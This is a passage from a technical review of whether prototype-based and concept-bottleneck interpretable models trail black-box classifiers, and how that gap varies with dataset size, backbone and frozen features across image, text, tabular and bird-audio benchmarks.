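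The differences between datasets are larger in F1. From the smallest dataset to the largest, ProtoPNet's gap is 2, 4 and 14 points, BRAIxProtoPNet++'s is 3, 2 and 9, and PIP-Net's is 4, 4 and 9. All three models lose most on the largest dataset, VinDr-Mammo, but this is weak evidence that the gap grows with data, because the F1 scores there average over five grades, while those on the other datasets cover the malignant class alone. The scores of ProtoPNet and BRAIxProtoPNet++ also varied widely between runs on VinDr-Mammo. PIP-Net's varied by only 3 points, so its 9-point loss is probably real, but nobody tuned the model for that task.

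The trend depends on which black box ProtoPNet is compared with. Pathak and colleagues also trained GMIC, a black box designed for mammograms that scans the whole image and then examines selected patches. ProtoPNet's AUC is 3 points below GMIC's on CBIS-DDSM, equal on CMMD and 1 point below on VinDr-Mammo, so the gap appears to close. ProtoPNet's AUC is 1 point above EfficientNet's on CBIS-DDSM, equal on CMMD and 2 points above on VinDr-Mammo. Only the ConvNeXt comparison keeps the backbone constant, and in that comparison the gap does not close.

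Dataset size could have a real effect that these numbers don't show. ProtoPNet's gap changes by one point from CBIS-DDSM to VinDr-Mammo, with a standard error of about 1.4 points from variation between training runs alone. More data may, for example, have narrowed the gap by two points while the harder task widened it by three. Comparing three datasets that differ in so many ways cannot separate these effects.

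### Mammograms and birds with one backbone

Two versions of the ProtoPNet paper provide another apparent case of a prototype model catching up with its baseline on a larger dataset. In the early version, Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 backbone on 1,520 mammogram crops from CBIS-DDSM. Its accuracy was 82.6 per cent, 1.4 points below the 84.0 per cent another group had reported for a plain VGG-16, and its AUC was 0.86, against 0.89 from a third group. In the later version, ProtoPNet with VGG-16 was trained on roughly 6,000 bird photographs and was 1.5 points better than its baseline.

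The mammogram set is larger than the bird set if size means images per class. It has 519 malignant and 1,001 benign images, while the bird set has about 30 images of each species. By that measure, ProtoPNet did better on the much smaller set. The loss on mammograms is also weak evidence, because a gap of 1.4 points on 328 test images is fewer than five images, and the two scores come from different groups, who may have prepared the images differently.

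### Thousands of photographs, few per class

The bird experiments are more useful for showing how much the gap varies when the dataset stays the same size, because Chen and colleagues repeated them with six backbones on the same training images.

A second set of scores comes from the car benchmark, Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training images of 196 car models (*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, 2023), or about 42 per model. Chen and colleagues put the accuracy loss on cars at no more than 3 per cent. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) lists ProtoPNet's car accuracy for all six backbones but gives no black-box scores. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) gives black-box scores for the two DenseNets.

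| Backbone | Birds: ProtoPNet | Birds: baseline | Birds: gap | Cars: ProtoPNet | Cars: baseline | Cars: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | −1.5 | 88.3 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 | 89.4 | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 3.1 | 88.8 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 3.5 | 88.5 | – | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | 0.3 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 2.0 |
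| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | 2.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 3.0 |

On the same bird data, the gap ranges from a 2.9-point lead for ProtoPNet to a 3.5-point loss. Most of the variation comes from the baselines, whose scores span 7.7 points, while ProtoPNet's span 4.1. ProtoPNet leads only with the two VGG networks, whose baselines are the weakest. Its accuracy losses may be larger than reported, because its released code measured accuracy on the test set during training.

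The same experiments are evidence against the simple argument that prototype models do worse because they have more weights to fit. Huang and colleagues counted the weights of the bird models for five of these backbones and found that ProtoPNet adds 0.5 to 0.6 million to each. With nearly the same number of extra weights and the same number of images, VGG-19 gains 2.9 points and ResNet-152 loses 3.5. Extra weights may still matter on 300 images, but they don't explain which bird models lose accuracy.

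The design of the prototype layer affects the gap about as much as the backbone does. Huang and colleagues also trained models on the birds with three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The original ProtoPNet trailed the plain transformers by 4.0, 4.1 and 6.5 points. TesNet, a later prototype model, matched the first, trailed the second by 1.8 points and led the third by 0.4. Their own design, which adds a loss to keep prototypes tied to the right place in the image, led by 2.4 to 3.1 points. With dataset size fixed, the prototype models therefore ranged from 6.5 points behind the plain transformers to about 3 points ahead.

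That range is much wider than the change one would expect from birds to cars, which have about 30 and 42 training images per class. If the gap shrank with the square root of that number, it would fall by 15 per cent, or half a point for a gap of three. In fact, the gap is larger on cars with both DenseNets. The DenseNet-121 result depends on which paper's ProtoPNet score one uses. *This Looks Like Those* reports 86.8 instead of 87.7, which makes the gap 2.9 points. That paper's own variant, which illustrates each prototype with several training patches, reaches 88.4 and reduces the gap to 1.3.

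The Stanford Dogs dataset has about 100 training images per class, three times as many as the bird dataset. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) gives baseline accuracies on it of 77.3 per cent for VGG-19, 84.1 for DenseNet-161 and 85.2 for ResNet-152. It lists the original ProtoPNet at 77.3 per cent without naming the backbone, so that model may have matched its baseline or fallen 7 or 8 points short. Deformable ProtoPNet reached 86.5 per cent with ResNet-152, 1.3 points above its baseline. Even with more images per class, one prototype design may trail its baseline badly while another beats it. Any effect of dataset size in these photographs is too small to distinguish from the differences between designs.

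### Small and large tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on tabular data. It tests nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 regression datasets and seven for choosing between two classes on 79 classification datasets. Each method had up to 50 tuning trials per setting and four-fold cross-validation. Using this many datasets could average out many differences between tasks. The study has no black-box baseline, so it can only compare interpretable methods of different flexibility with one another as datasets grow.

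Billa and colleagues sorted the regression datasets into three groups by number of samples and ranked the methods in each. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did exceptionally well on the small datasets but lost ground to the other methods on larger ones. Longer searches didn't help, so a lack of computing time was not the cause. The formulas stayed very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and Billa and colleagues blame the strict penalty for length. This pattern resembles the curve predicted for a restricted model.

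K-nearest neighbours, the method closest to a prototype model, had the opposite weakness. It stores the training cases and predicts from the few most similar to the new one. It suffered most when a dataset had many features and few samples, because no stored case was then likely to be close to a new one. Scarce data hurt it more than they hurt symbolic regression, even though it has even less to fit. This is a reason to doubt that comparing cases is a good strategy for small datasets in general, although ProtoPNet is less exposed to the problem because training adjusts its features so that similar images lie close together.

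Neither result carries over to classification, which is what prototype models do. Billa and colleagues split the 79 classification datasets into a smaller and a larger half and found no significant pattern in the rankings. They then trained a model to use eight characteristics of a dataset, including its size, to predict how much one method would beat another. It usually succeeded for regression, but for classification it rarely did better than predicting the average difference every time. With about 40 datasets in each half, the comparison should have revealed a large, general effect of size on the ranking of these classifiers, but it might have missed an effect of one or two points. The gap to a black box could also have changed for all seven methods together without altering their ranking.

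### A prototype model trained on 32 to 1,024 texts

Training models on subsets of a single dataset shows the effect of dataset size without changing the task. Experiments that do this and compare ProtoPNet or PIP-Net with a baseline that uses the same backbone are hard to find. The closest ones test only prototype models or only non-prototype baselines.

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, varied the training-set size of ProtoSurE, a prototype model for text. ProtoSurE imitates a large language model's classifications so that people can see plausible reasons for them. It splits a text into sentences, turns each sentence into a vector with a pretrained encoder, and compares the vectors with 10 to 100 prototypes. Each prototype is paired with the training sentence nearest to it. In a hotel review, for example, one sentence might match a prototype about cleanliness and another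 a prototype about the staff. A linear layer converts the similarities into class scores, which the model adds up across sentences.

Wei and colleagues trained ProtoSurE on 32 to 1,024 texts, for four language models and three datasets. With 128 texts, it agreed with the language model on 80 to 85 per cent of new texts in most cases, and it usually improved little beyond 512. On hotel reviews labelled by Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 95.0 per cent with 128 texts to 98.4 with 1,024. On encyclopedia entries labelled by Mistral-7B, agreement rose only from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent.

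These pairs of scores suggest different kinds of learning curve. Suppose the rate of disagreement follows *a* + *b*/√*n*, where *a* is the part that more data cannot remove. For the hotel reviews, disagreement falls from 5.0 to 1.6 per cent, so *a* is about zero. For the encyclopedia entries, it falls from 14.5 to 13.0 per cent, so *a* is about 12 per cent. This is only an illustration, because a curve with two unknowns can always be fitted to two points. It shows that a prototype model can approach its target closely on one task and level off well short of it on another.

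The experiment cannot show that prototypes cause the levelling off, because Wei and colleagues did not train an ordinary classifier on the same texts and labels as a baseline. Any model would find it hard to imitate a language model that labels similar texts inconsistently. ProtoSurE reached only about 70 per cent agreement with Llama-3.2-3B on the encyclopedia entries, compared with 87 per cent or more for the other three language models, although the entries and the prototype design were the same. ProtoSurE also receives scores for how much each word influenced the language model, and this extra information raised agreement by 0.6 to 0.8 points on average. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the language model, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce all of the language model's mistakes.

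### Concept bottleneck models on fractions of their data

A better comparison with a black box exists for another interpretable design, the concept bottleneck model. It first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, such as bone spurs or wing colour, and then computes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Like the prototype layer, the concept layer limits the information that passes from the backbone to the prediction. But someone has to label which concepts are present in the training images, whereas ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from class labels alone.

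*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) compares three ways of training a model that first predicts concepts and then uses them to make its final prediction. The independent version trains the two stages separately, with the true concepts as input to the second stage. The sequential version trains the second stage on the first stage's predictions. The joint version trains both stages at once, minimising a weighted sum of the concept and final prediction errors. The baseline, called the standard model, has the same layers but ignores the concept labels. Another control, the multitask model, learns to predict the concepts as a side task but doesn't have to use them for its final prediction.

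One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The training set had 21,340 observations from 2,456 people. The score for this task is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake on the grading scale. The other task was the bird benchmark, with 112 concepts such as beak shape. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

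| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grades | Birds: wrong species, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (black box) | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Multitask (no bottleneck) | 0.425 | 16.2 |

Koh and colleagues then retrained the models on random parts of the training and validation data. On the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck with about a quarter of the data (about 5,300 observations) did as well as the standard model with all 21,340. This is one of the clearest results in favour of an interpretable design on limited data.

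The extra labels probably explain this more than the bottleneck does. The bottleneck model learns from eleven labels per X-ray, while the standard model learns from one. The multitask model also learns from all eleven but has no bottleneck, and on the full dataset it achieves 0.016 of the 0.023 improvement. The remaining 0.007 is within the random variation of the multitask model's runs. The concepts are also unusually informative, because radiologists use them directly to decide the grade.

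A quarter of the data may also include far more than a quarter of the patients. The full training set has almost nine observations per person, because the study imaged both knees over several years. Koh and colleagues describe the sampling as uniformly random and don't mention selecting by patient. If they drew single observations and each person had the same number, a quarter of the observations would still include about 92 per cent of the people. A hospital with a quarter as many patients would be worse off than this experiment suggests.

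On birds, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model with little data, but its error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with all the data. The gap therefore changed sign and grew as the dataset grew, as the theory predicts for a restricted model. The sequential and independent versions were less accurate than the standard model at every size, so a bottleneck doesn't guarantee an advantage when data is scarce.

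Shared concepts plausibly help the joint model when there are few images. Every concept that Koh and colleagues kept applies to at least ten species, so a training set with five photographs per species has at least fifty examples of a concept such as black wings. ProtoPNet cannot pool examples across species because each of its prototypes belongs to one class. ProtoPool comes closer, but it has to learn the shared parts without labels.

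For the learning curves, Koh and colleagues saved computation by tuning the models on the full dataset and reusing those settings for every smaller subset. They used the reduced validation data only to choose when to stop training. The reused settings may suit one model better than another when there is less data, which could explain a slight lead with few images.

### Why concept labels save data

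Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case mathematically. The image is a list of d random numbers, the k concepts are linear functions of the image plus noise, and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. The noise in the concepts has variance σ_C² and the noise in the target has variance σ_Y². Excess error is the error of a fitted model beyond that of the best possible predictor. As n grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is at most

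[ (k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / [ σ_Y² + σ_C² ]

The standard model estimates d weights from a target that contains both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model learns the d weights for each concept from concept labels, which contain only the concept noise. It then estimates just k weights from the noisier target.

With 100 image features, 10 concepts, a concept noise of 0.1 and a target noise of 0.9, the ratio is at most 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 0.19. The standard model's excess error is roughly d/n here, which is 0.10 at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 10,000. The bottleneck's is about 0.019 and 0.0019, so its advantage shrinks from about 0.08 to 0.008 as the dataset grows. Swapping the two noise levels, so that the concepts are hard to recognise but determine the target almost exactly, raises the ratio to 0.91 and removes most of the advantage.

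In this analysis, the interpretable model starts ahead and the black box catches up but never overtakes it, because the concepts are assumed to contain everything in the image that helps predict the target. The joint model's loss of accuracy on the full bird dataset suggests that this assumption fails there, at least for 112 concepts that are the same for every bird of a species.

The fourfold saving in data depends on concept labels, so the formula doesn't predict it for ProtoPNet, which is trained without them. ProtoPNet has to learn both what its prototypes should represent and how to weight them from the same noisy target. A narrow layer can still reduce overfitting.

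### Concept models without concept labels

Some newer concept models are closer to prototype models because they do not need people to label concepts on the training images. Many get their concepts from a pretrained model that connects images with text. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports learning curves for two of them on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 500 training images in each of 100 classes. The new model, HypCBM, did as well with 10 per cent of the data as the older LF-CBM did with all of it. With 1 per cent, or five images per class, LF-CBM's results varied much more between training runs than HypCBM's.

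A tenfold difference between two interpretable models is larger than the fourfold difference between Koh's bottleneck and its black box, so a learning curve for one interpretable design is a poor guide to another. But the curves include no black box, so they don't show whether HypCBM loses or gains accuracy relative to one as data becomes scarce. *DCBM* (2024) also lacks this comparison. It reports only a modest drop in accuracy when a concept model is trained on 50 images per class, but an ordinary classifier on the same pretrained features might have lost just as little.

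Some designs keep their accuracy by letting the network bypass the concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested hybrids on artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the class. The hybrids were no worse than an ordinary network, apparently because they learned to give the concept layer little weight. When the concept predictions on the bird dataset had to be either 0 or 1, the ordinary bottleneck model lost substantial accuracy, but the hybrids' accuracy hardly changed. If the accuracy gap between a hybrid and an ordinary network stayed constant as the dataset grew, it would therefore be weak evidence about how much interpretability reduces accuracy, since the hybrid may use its concepts less at some dataset sizes than at others.

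*AnyBottle* (2026) compares its concept model with a black box, which the newer learning curves don't do. On six image datasets, the concept model matches or exceeds the accuracy of the black box that teaches it, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods use. On ISIC-7, a skin-lesion dataset, the differences between all the methods and the black box were smaller, and the black box was weak. But the experiments don't vary the number of training images. Retraining both models on fractions of each dataset would show whether the concept model still matches the black box with a few hundred images, provided that the black box is never trained on more data than the concept model.

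## Whether pretrained features remove the cost

For most of the prototype models described so far, researchers trained the backbone and the prototypes together on the small dataset. They can instead freeze the pretrained backbone and train only a prototype head, which consists of the prototypes and the layer that turns the input's similarities to them into class scores. Training then uses the few labelled examples only to set the prototypes' positions and their weights in the class scores.

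### What remains to be learned

With 300 images, a trainable backbone can overfit by rearranging its features to separate the training images in ways that don't hold for new patients. A frozen backbone prevents this because training on other data has already fixed which patches lie close together. Freezing also prevents one cause of prototype collapse, in which the backbone moves different textures to the same point, although two prototypes may still settle on the same texture.

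A prototype head still has more weights to fit than a linear layer, and freezing has a price. If the pretrained features of two diagnoses overlap, no placement of the prototypes can separate them. In the learning curve a + b/√n, freezing should therefore reduce b but may raise a. The same limit applies to an ordinary classifier on frozen features, so the total gap between a frozen prototype model and a fine-tuned black box has two parts:

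total gap = (fine-tuned baseline − frozen baseline) + (frozen baseline − frozen prototype model)

The difference between the two baselines is the cost of freezing. Only the difference between the two frozen models measures the cost of prototypes.

### Low-rank updates for few-shot classification

One compromise between freezing a backbone and retraining all of it is to allow only small changes. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts*. They attribute prototype models' difficulty with few examples to two problems. First, the backbone has far more weights than the prototype layer, so fine-tuning mostly changes the backbone, and a few labels are too weak a signal to keep its features well organised. Second, pretraining teaches a network to recognise whole objects, whereas prototypes have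 to distinguish parts, such as a beak from a back. Full fine-tuning is meant to correct this mismatch, but according to Ji and colleagues it ends up mixing the parts together and making the prototypes collapse.

Their model, LE-ProtoPNet, keeps the original weights W₀ of a backbone called DINO, which learned from images without labels, and adds a low-rank correction:

W = W₀ + α · B · A

A and B are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension of 8, and α is a fixed scale. If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it has 589,824 weights, while A and B together have 12,288, about 2 per cent as many. LE-ProtoPNet has three such corrections, and a small network sets how much of each to apply to each patch. These amounts also depend on how the patch relates to the learned prototypes, so each correction can specialise in certain parts.

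The classifier combines ProtoPNet's image parts with the class averages of few-shot networks. It compares every patch of an image with 312 learned vectors and summarises the image as 312 numbers, one per vector. For a new class, it averages each number over the labelled examples. It then assigns a new image to the class whose averages are most similar to the image's own numbers.

Ji and colleagues tested the model on six image collections. In the 5-way 5-shot task, the model sorts images into five new classes, given five labelled examples of each, so guessing would be 20 per cent accurate. The best earlier prototype model is ProtoS-ViT (described below) on birds and CIFAR-FS, the model by Huang and colleagues on mini-ImageNet, and a ProtoPNet variant called ST-ProtoPNet on the rest.

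| Dataset | ProtoPNet | Best earlier prototype model | LE-ProtoPNet | Lead over best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 74.20 | 86.12 | 92.07 | 5.95 |
| Cars | 77.10 | 88.65 | 92.20 | 3.55 |
| Aircraft | 69.87 | 87.21 | 89.13 | 1.92 |
| mini-ImageNet | 67.27 | 87.38 | 87.17 | −0.21 |
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 71.43 | 79.67 | 86.40 | 6.73 |
| DTD (textures) | 57.97 | 73.20 | 76.15 | 2.95 |

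These results show progress among prototype models, but they don't measure the accuracy gap between prototype and black-box models because they include no black-box few-shot method. The earlier models may also have been treated unevenly. ST-ProtoPNet scores 11.6 points above ProtoPNet on cars but 10.5 points below it on birds, which is hard to explain by differences in model design alone.

An experiment on the birds tests the diagnosis more directly. With five examples per class, a version labelled "linear probe", presumably with a frozen backbone, reached 78.2 per cent. Full fine-tuning reached 86.1, a single low-rank correction 87.7, and the complete model 92.1. With one example per class, the scores were 70.4, 71.8, 78.0 and 83.4, in the same order. Low-rank updates did better than full fine-tuning, as Ji and colleagues expected. But full fine-tuning also did better than the linear probe,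 so changing the backbone helped more than it hurt.

Ji and colleagues trained the backbone on 9,374 photographs of other bird species, then froze every weight before testing on new species. They used the few labelled examples only to compute class averages, so the backbone did not have to adapt to five images. The experiment, like those with earlier few-shot networks, is therefore weak evidence about how a model would perform at a hospital with only 300 scans.

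Part of the accuracy also comes from outside the prototypes. The complete model supplements the 312 numbers with a second set, computed from averaged features of early, middle and late layers. A heat map cannot show this second set because it has no location in the image. Without it, accuracy on birds falls from 83.4 to 79.8 per cent with one example, and from 92.1 to 91.7 per cent with five.

### Three heads on the same bird recordings

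Bird sound provides a better comparison because Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, trained prototype and ordinary heads on the same frozen features. The features came from Bird-MAE, a backbone they first pretrained on 1.7 million clips covering 9,735 species. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of its input, here a spectrogram (a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other). Bird-MAE divides a five-second clip into 256 patches, and its large version describes each patch with 1,024 numbers.

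The heads differ in how they combine the patches z₁ to z₂₅₆ into a score for one species. Leaving out constants, the scores are:

linear head: w · (z₁ + … + z₂₅₆) / 256

attention head: w · (a₁z₁ + … + a₂₅₆z₂₅₆)

prototype head: Σⱼ wⱼ · maxᵢ cos(pⱼ, zᵢ)

The linear head gives every patch the same weight. The attention head computes new weights aᵢ for each clip, so it can give more weight to the patches that contain a call. The prototype head has 20 prototypes per species. It scores each prototype by its highest cosine similarity to any patch, then combines the scores in a final sum with no negative weights.

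Rauch and colleagues measured mean average precision (MAP). For each species, they rank the test clips by the model's score, and average precision is high when the clips that contain the species rank near the top. MAP is the mean over all species, here multiplied by 100. The table shows results with the large backbone and the full training set for the High Sierra Nevada, which has 21 species.

| Head on frozen Bird-MAE | Weights to train | MAP |
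|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21,000 | 13.29 |
| Small neural network on averaged features | 535,000 | 15.22 |
| Attention | 2.1 million | 47.81 |
| Prototype | 430,000 | 49.97 |

The prototype head's lead of almost 37 points over the linear head is weak evidence for prototypes, because the linear head sees only an average of the 256 patches. A short call may occupy only four patches, so it makes up 1.6 per cent of the average and background sound makes up the rest. The small neural network has more weights than the prototype head but sees the same average as the linear head, and it does almost as badly. The attention head is the fairer baseline because it also has access to the individual patches. It recovers 34.5 points of the lead, which leaves the prototype head 2.2 points ahead.

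Even that 2.2-point lead is uncertain, because Rauch and colleagues used the High Sierra Nevada data to choose their settings, and the prototype head had more settings to choose, including the number of prototypes. With 15 prototypes per species instead of 20, the prototype head scored 47.47, slightly below attention, and with 10 it scored 43.78. However, it also led attention with two other sizes of Bird-MAE, by 0.7 points with the base model and 1.8 with the largest.

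A fine-tuned Bird-MAE with a linear layer on averaged features scored 53.15. Freezing the backbone and using attention lowered the score by 5.3 points, and replacing attention with prototypes raised it by 2.2, leaving a total gap of 3.2 points between the frozen prototype model and the fine-tuned one. Rauch and colleagues also report an average gap of about three points between frozen and fine-tuned models across their datasets, but their fine-tuned models have a prototype layer too, so that figure measures the effect of freezing, not of prototypes.

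### One, five and ten recordings per species

Rauch and colleagues then cut the training data to one, five or ten clips per species and averaged the results over three random selections. The prototype head beat both other heads at every size on all eight datasets. With five clips per species, it led the attention head by about 6 to 18 points. The table shows the MAP for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Head | 1 clip | 5 clips | 10 clips | Full training set |
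|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Sierra Nevada, 21 species | Prototype | 9.91 | 27.88 | 38.65 | 49.97 |
| | Attention | 6.48 | 19.01 | 31.58 | 47.81 |
| | Linear | 3.21 | 3.57 | 4.06 | 13.29 |
| Amazon Basin, 132 species | Prototype | 14.36 | 26.83 | 29.33 | 31.38 |
| | Attention | 3.17 | 14.08 | 20.69 | – |
| | Linear | 2.49 | 4.09 | 5.41 | 6.63 |

The High Sierra Nevada scores provide a rare learning curve for a prototype model alongside a suitable baseline on the same features. The prototype head outscores the attention head by 3.4 points with one clip, 8.9 with five, 7.1 with ten and 2.2 with the full set. Apart from the single-clip result, where both heads have learned little, the lead shrinks as data is added. This would be expected if the prototype head has less to learn, and it has about a fifth as many weights as the attention head.

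On the Amazon Basin dataset, the prototype head reached 93 per cent of its full-data score with ten clips per species. But the full dataset had only about 44 clips per species (5,743 clips for 132 species), because Rauch and colleagues capped the number per species to reduce label noise. On the Hawaiian dataset, which had about 480 clips per species, the prototype head reached only 70 per cent of its full-data score with ten (21.06 against 29.97). Ten examples per class therefore can't generally replace hundreds.

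The training schedule may have put the attention head at a disadvantage. All heads trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. If the batch size stayed at 128, the 21 clips fit into one batch, so 50 epochs gave only 50 updates. The prototypes had a learning rate of 0.04, a hundred times the general rate of 0.0004, so they could move much further in those updates. Training the attention head for longer or with its own tuned learning rate would show how much of the lead remains.

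### Features that do not suit prototypes

The prototype head did much worse when the backbone was pretrained on general audio. Audio-MAE was pretrained in a similar way to Bird-MAE, but on AudioSet, a collection of all kinds of sounds. On the High Sierra Nevada data, its frozen features gave a MAP of 20.89 with prototypes and 31.43 with attention, a gap of 10.5 points. Switching to Bird-MAE of the same size raised the attention head's score by 11.7 points and the prototype head's by 23.0. The two backbones differ in their training recipe as well as their data, so pretraining on bird recordings may not explain the whole improvement.

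A likely reason is that the prototype head uses the distances between features as they are. If two calls of the same species lie far apart in Audio-MAE's features, one prototype cannot match both. With a backbone of this size, the attention head has about 1.2 million weights to transform the features before combining them, so it can partly correct a poor arrangement. When the features are frozen, their geometry is the main restriction on the prototype head, and whether that helps or hurts depends on how well the geometry fits the task.

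The type of pretraining matters too. SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same input. Even with a SimCLR backbone pretrained on bird recordings, the prototype head scored below the linear head on six of the eight datasets, by 0.1 to 3.3 points. SimCLR compares whole clips, so its averaged features may be more informative than its individual patches, which would favour the linear head. However, this backbone is also much smaller than Bird-MAE and has a different architecture.

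These results suggest that a large pretrained backbone won't necessarily work well for medical images. A network trained on everyday photographs may suit mammograms as poorly as Audio-MAE suits birdsong. A hospital can check this with little compute by training a prototype head and an attention head on the same frozen features and comparing them in cross-validation.

### Frozen features for photographs and medical images

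Two papers compare prototype image classifiers for frozen backbones with a linear classifier on DINOv2, a successor of DINO. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) first summarises an image's patches as five vectors, which tend to correspond to parts such as a bird's head or wings. It then compares these vectors with learned prototypes, three for each class and others for the background. *ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) compares the patches themselves with up to 300 prototypes that all classes share. Its training favours explanations with few prototypes, and the finished model for 200 bird species keeps 39.

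Both models in the following comparison used a large DINOv2 backbone, though ProtoS-ViT used a slightly revised version. Scores are accuracy in per cent, with the gap to the linear classifier in brackets.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | ComFe | ProtoS-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 90.5 | 89.2 (1.3) | 85.2 (5.3) |
| Cars | 90.1 | 93.6 (−3.5) | 93.5 (−3.4) |
| Pets | 96.6 | 95.9 (0.7) | 95.2 (1.4) |

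Both prototype models beat the linear classifier on cars but do worse than it on birds and pets. The number of examples doesn't explain this, since the pet dataset has more images per class than the car dataset (about 199 versus 83, counting training and test images together). ComFe also beats the linear classifier on aircraft, food and ImageNet, and does slightly worse on flowers. With a small backbone, its lead on cars grows to 9.5 points.

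The linear classifier is again a weak control. It uses a single summary vector that DINOv2 computes for the whole image, while both prototype models work with patches. ComFe's head also contains attention layers and has 8 to 57 million weights, depending on the backbone. Its gain on cars could come from those layers. Neither comparison includes an attention head without prototypes, the control that changed the conclusion for birdsong.

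ProtoS-ViT loses accuracy on birds partly because its explanations are kept short. When Turbé and colleagues changed the penalty so that the model kept 113 prototypes instead of 39, accuracy rose from 85.2 to 86.7 per cent, still 3.8 points below the linear classifier. On FunnyBirds, which has 50,000 artificial training images, training the backbone as well did not improve accuracy (95 per cent, against 96 with a frozen backbone) and made the prototypes less consistent.

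ComFe has one practical advantage for small datasets. Mannix and colleagues used almost the same settings for every dataset, changing only the batch size and the number of epochs for ImageNet. If those settings also work on medical images, a team with 300 scans could avoid most of the tuning that a small validation set makes unreliable. But none of the nine datasets in their main comparison is medical.

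Turbé and colleagues did test medical images, using a frozen backbone from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on scientific images and their captions. The results say little about the accuracy gap:

- On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, ProtoS-ViT reached 82.8 per cent, and the black-box BiomedCLIP reached 83. The BiomedCLIP score comes from a graph in another paper and from training on only 100 examples, while the X-ray dataset has about 30,000 images.
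- On microscope images of lung tissue, ProtoS-ViT reached 100 per cent and BiomedCLIP 65. BiomedCLIP had no labelled examples of the task at all.
- On skin lesions, ProtoS-ViT reached 77.5 per cent, with no baseline.

Turbé and colleagues describe their prototype model's accuracy on medical images as on par with the black box's. The X-ray result could equally suggest that the prototype model needed far more labels to reach the same score. All three datasets have at least 25,000 images, so the results don't show how the model performs with a small training set.

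### ProtoQuant and backbones already trained on the task

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares a prototype model with a black box on several backbones. The method starts with a trained classifier, freezes its backbone and builds a codebook, a fixed list of prototypes that all classes share. The first stage, which uses no labels, assigns each patch of the training images to the most similar prototype and moves each prototype towards its patches, much as a clustering algorithm would. The second stage replaces the classifier's last layer with non-negative weights from prototypes to classes.

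The table shows ProtoQuant's accuracy, with the gap to the original classifier in brackets.

| Backbone | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.5 (2.0) | 88.2 (0.8) | 88.0 (1.0) | 95.4 (−2.6) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 (0.8) | 92.6 (−0.2) | 91.2 (0.8) | 97.0 (0.1) |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9 (0.0) | 91.0 (−1.1) | 89.8 (0.0) | 95.0 (1.4) |

The average gap is about 0.25 points, and only one of the twelve differences exceeds two points. On the much larger ImageNet, ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points with ResNet-50, 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with a vision transformer. Good features therefore seem to keep the accuracy loss from a prototype head small on both small and large datasets.

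ProtoQuant's backbone is also frozen, but it appears to have been trained on the task's labels, unlike DINOv2 and Bird-MAE. Janusz and colleagues even use the original classifier's last layer to check the bird codebook. Because the method converts an accurate black box into a prototype model, someone must first train that black box on the small dataset. If it has overfitted 300 scans, ProtoQuant uses the same overfitted features.

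The small gap also depends on how many prototypes contribute to each class. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone on birds, accuracy was 87.8 per cent when every class could use the whole codebook. When each class was limited to its ten most important prototypes, accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. Further training raised it to 86.1 per cent, 2.3 points below the black box. That is the more relevant gap for a readable model, because a person can inspect ten prototypes but hardly thousands.

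### Whether the prototypes are still training examples

ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto real training patches. None of the five newer models does this, so their accuracy comes from less restricted prototypes.

They differ in what they can show the user instead. Janusz and colleagues illustrate each codebook entry with the nearest training patches. They call their prototypes grounded in the training data because clustering places them among real patches, but each entry is closer to an average than to an example. ComFe similarly shows the training image parts closest to a class prototype. On birds, usually only one of the three prototypes for a species is close to any training image, and the other two go unused.

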